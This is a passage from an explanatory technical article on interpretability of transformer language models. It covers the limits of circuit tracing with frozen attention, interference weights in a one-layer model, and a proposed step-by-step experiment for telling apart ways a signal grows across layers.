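Circuit tracing avoids some of this disturbance by describing a single normal run. Researchers replace the MLPs with sparse features, as Goodfire did for the greater-than task, and draw a graph of how strongly each feature affects the others. Each connection has a fixed strength only if researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. This makes the graph readable, but it removes two of the places where a signal could grow.

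In the earlier example, an attention head's output rises by 2.3 logits when component A redirects its attention. If the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows the head copying information from the helpful position, and the whole 2.3 is attributed to the components that wrote that information. Only the direct effect of 0.2 is attributed to A, so its gain appears to be 1 instead of about 12.

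Attention patterns can greatly affect the strength of an answer. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on the name-choice task, which raised its logit difference to 11.6 after three passes through the data. Copying only the attention patterns of the circuit's heads from the retrained model into the original improved the original's performance. Chhabra and colleagues use "amplification" to mean improvement over training, not growth from layer to layer.

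Jermyn and colleagues have tried several ways to include attention in the graphs. Adding features for the outputs of attention layers showed where attention moved information, but helped the researchers interpret the graphs less than they had hoped. The substitute that combines heads, described above, takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them either. For a multiple-choice question, this leaves out the main step, which is selecting which option to attend to.

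Two of the approaches that Jermyn and colleagues tried could in principle explain the attention patterns. The first trains a wide attention layer to imitate the original, but they ran into training difficulties they couldn't resolve. The second learns matched pairs of features, one for the position that attends and one for the position attended to, and adds up their contributions to the attention score. They consider the second approach more promising, but describe all the work as preliminary.

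The substitute features also leave a reconstruction error, the part of the MLP's output that they don't reproduce. If the features miss 10% of the output and a weak signal makes up 5% of that output, the whole signal could be in the missing part. The graph would then show the later effect without its source.

### A large connection may have no function

Researchers could try to read the connections from the weights instead of intervening. The alignment between a core neuron's output weights and a later unit's input weights helped Ahmad and colleagues predict which slopes would be large, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but it didn't predict whether a slope would be positive or negative.

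Superposition can also cause weights to connect unrelated features. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines this in a one-layer transformer without normalisation. The researchers wrote out the connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and output scores, which turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

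Ranking a model's connections by size can put one that has little effect at the top. For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection has little effect because other paths through the model outweigh it.

The researchers therefore measured two other properties. A connection's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its *helpfulness* is how much the model's loss rises without it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but some harmful ones ranked high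 in effectiveness in particular cases.

Most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it took a lot of data to tell whether a connection with a small effect helped or hurt overall. One study used a billion tokens to measure this for a random sample of connections. A study with a few hundred prompts could find a strong path from an early signal to the answer but not be able to tell whether the model benefits from it. This would be even harder in a larger model with normalisation and dozens of layers, because each connection's effect would also depend on the normalisation divisor and the layers in between.

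### An experiment that would separate the four processes

A sequence of measurements could overcome all these obstacles, though no single measurement does. One example involves the prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, and a component A halfway through the network.

1. Move A's output in equal steps from its value on the Louvre prompt (dose 0) to its value on the Colosseum prompt (dose 1), and run the rest of the model on the Colosseum prompt. Check each step against the natural range of A's output.
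2. Freeze all later components and normalisation divisors at their values from the unaltered Colosseum run. The change in the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is now A's direct effect alone.
3. Release only the final divisor and compare several unrelated pairs of tokens. Then freeze it again.
4. Release the later components one at a time, each with the normalisation at its own input. Record the component's output as well as the logits, because a component can pass a signal on without affecting the logits itself.
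5. Release them in pairs, starting with components whose outputs changed in step 4 and the components after them.
6. Repeat everything with random directions that have the same length as A's signal and the same direct effect. Differences between unrelated prompts, adjusted in the same way, would make a stricter control.

Let $\Delta_{BF}$ be the change in the logit difference between doses 0 and 1 when only B and F are free, and $\Delta_\varnothing$ the change when everything is frozen. The interaction between the two components is

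$$I_{BF} = \Delta_{BF} - \Delta_B - \Delta_F + \Delta_\varnothing$$

In the small network with F added, this is 0.4 − 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.8. The negative value reveals the compensation that reduced the gain from 6 to 2. A positive value would mean that the two components enlarge the effect only together, for example because one passes the signal to the other.

The table shows the results that would support each process, using the small network without F for the numbers.

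| Process | Change at dose 0.5 and dose 1, relative to dose 0 | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.1 and 0.2 with B frozen, 0.6 and 1.2 with B free | Random directions with the same direct effect produce a smaller response in B |
| Triggering | 0.1 and 0.2 with B frozen, 0.1 and 1.2 with B free | Smaller steps locate a jump, with little response from B on either side |
| Accumulation | 0.1 and 0.2 whether B is frozen or free | The answer's lead still grows from layer to layer in the unaltered run |
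| Rescaling | The extra change appears when only the final divisor is free | All logit differences change by the same further percentage, including those between unrelated tokens |

If changes in random directions grow as much as A's signal, the later layers amplify changes in general, and the result provides little information about the answer. If the signal grows only when all components are free to change, the effect depends on interactions among more than two components. Testing each group separately soon becomes impractical, since 100 later components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Gong and colleagues' method avoids this by comparing a component's effect with and without a whole group, which captures every interaction with that group at once.

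The response may also fit neither of the first two rows. If the signal passes through an attention softmax, for example, the gain depends on the dose, so the researcher should report the whole dose-response curve instead of a single number.
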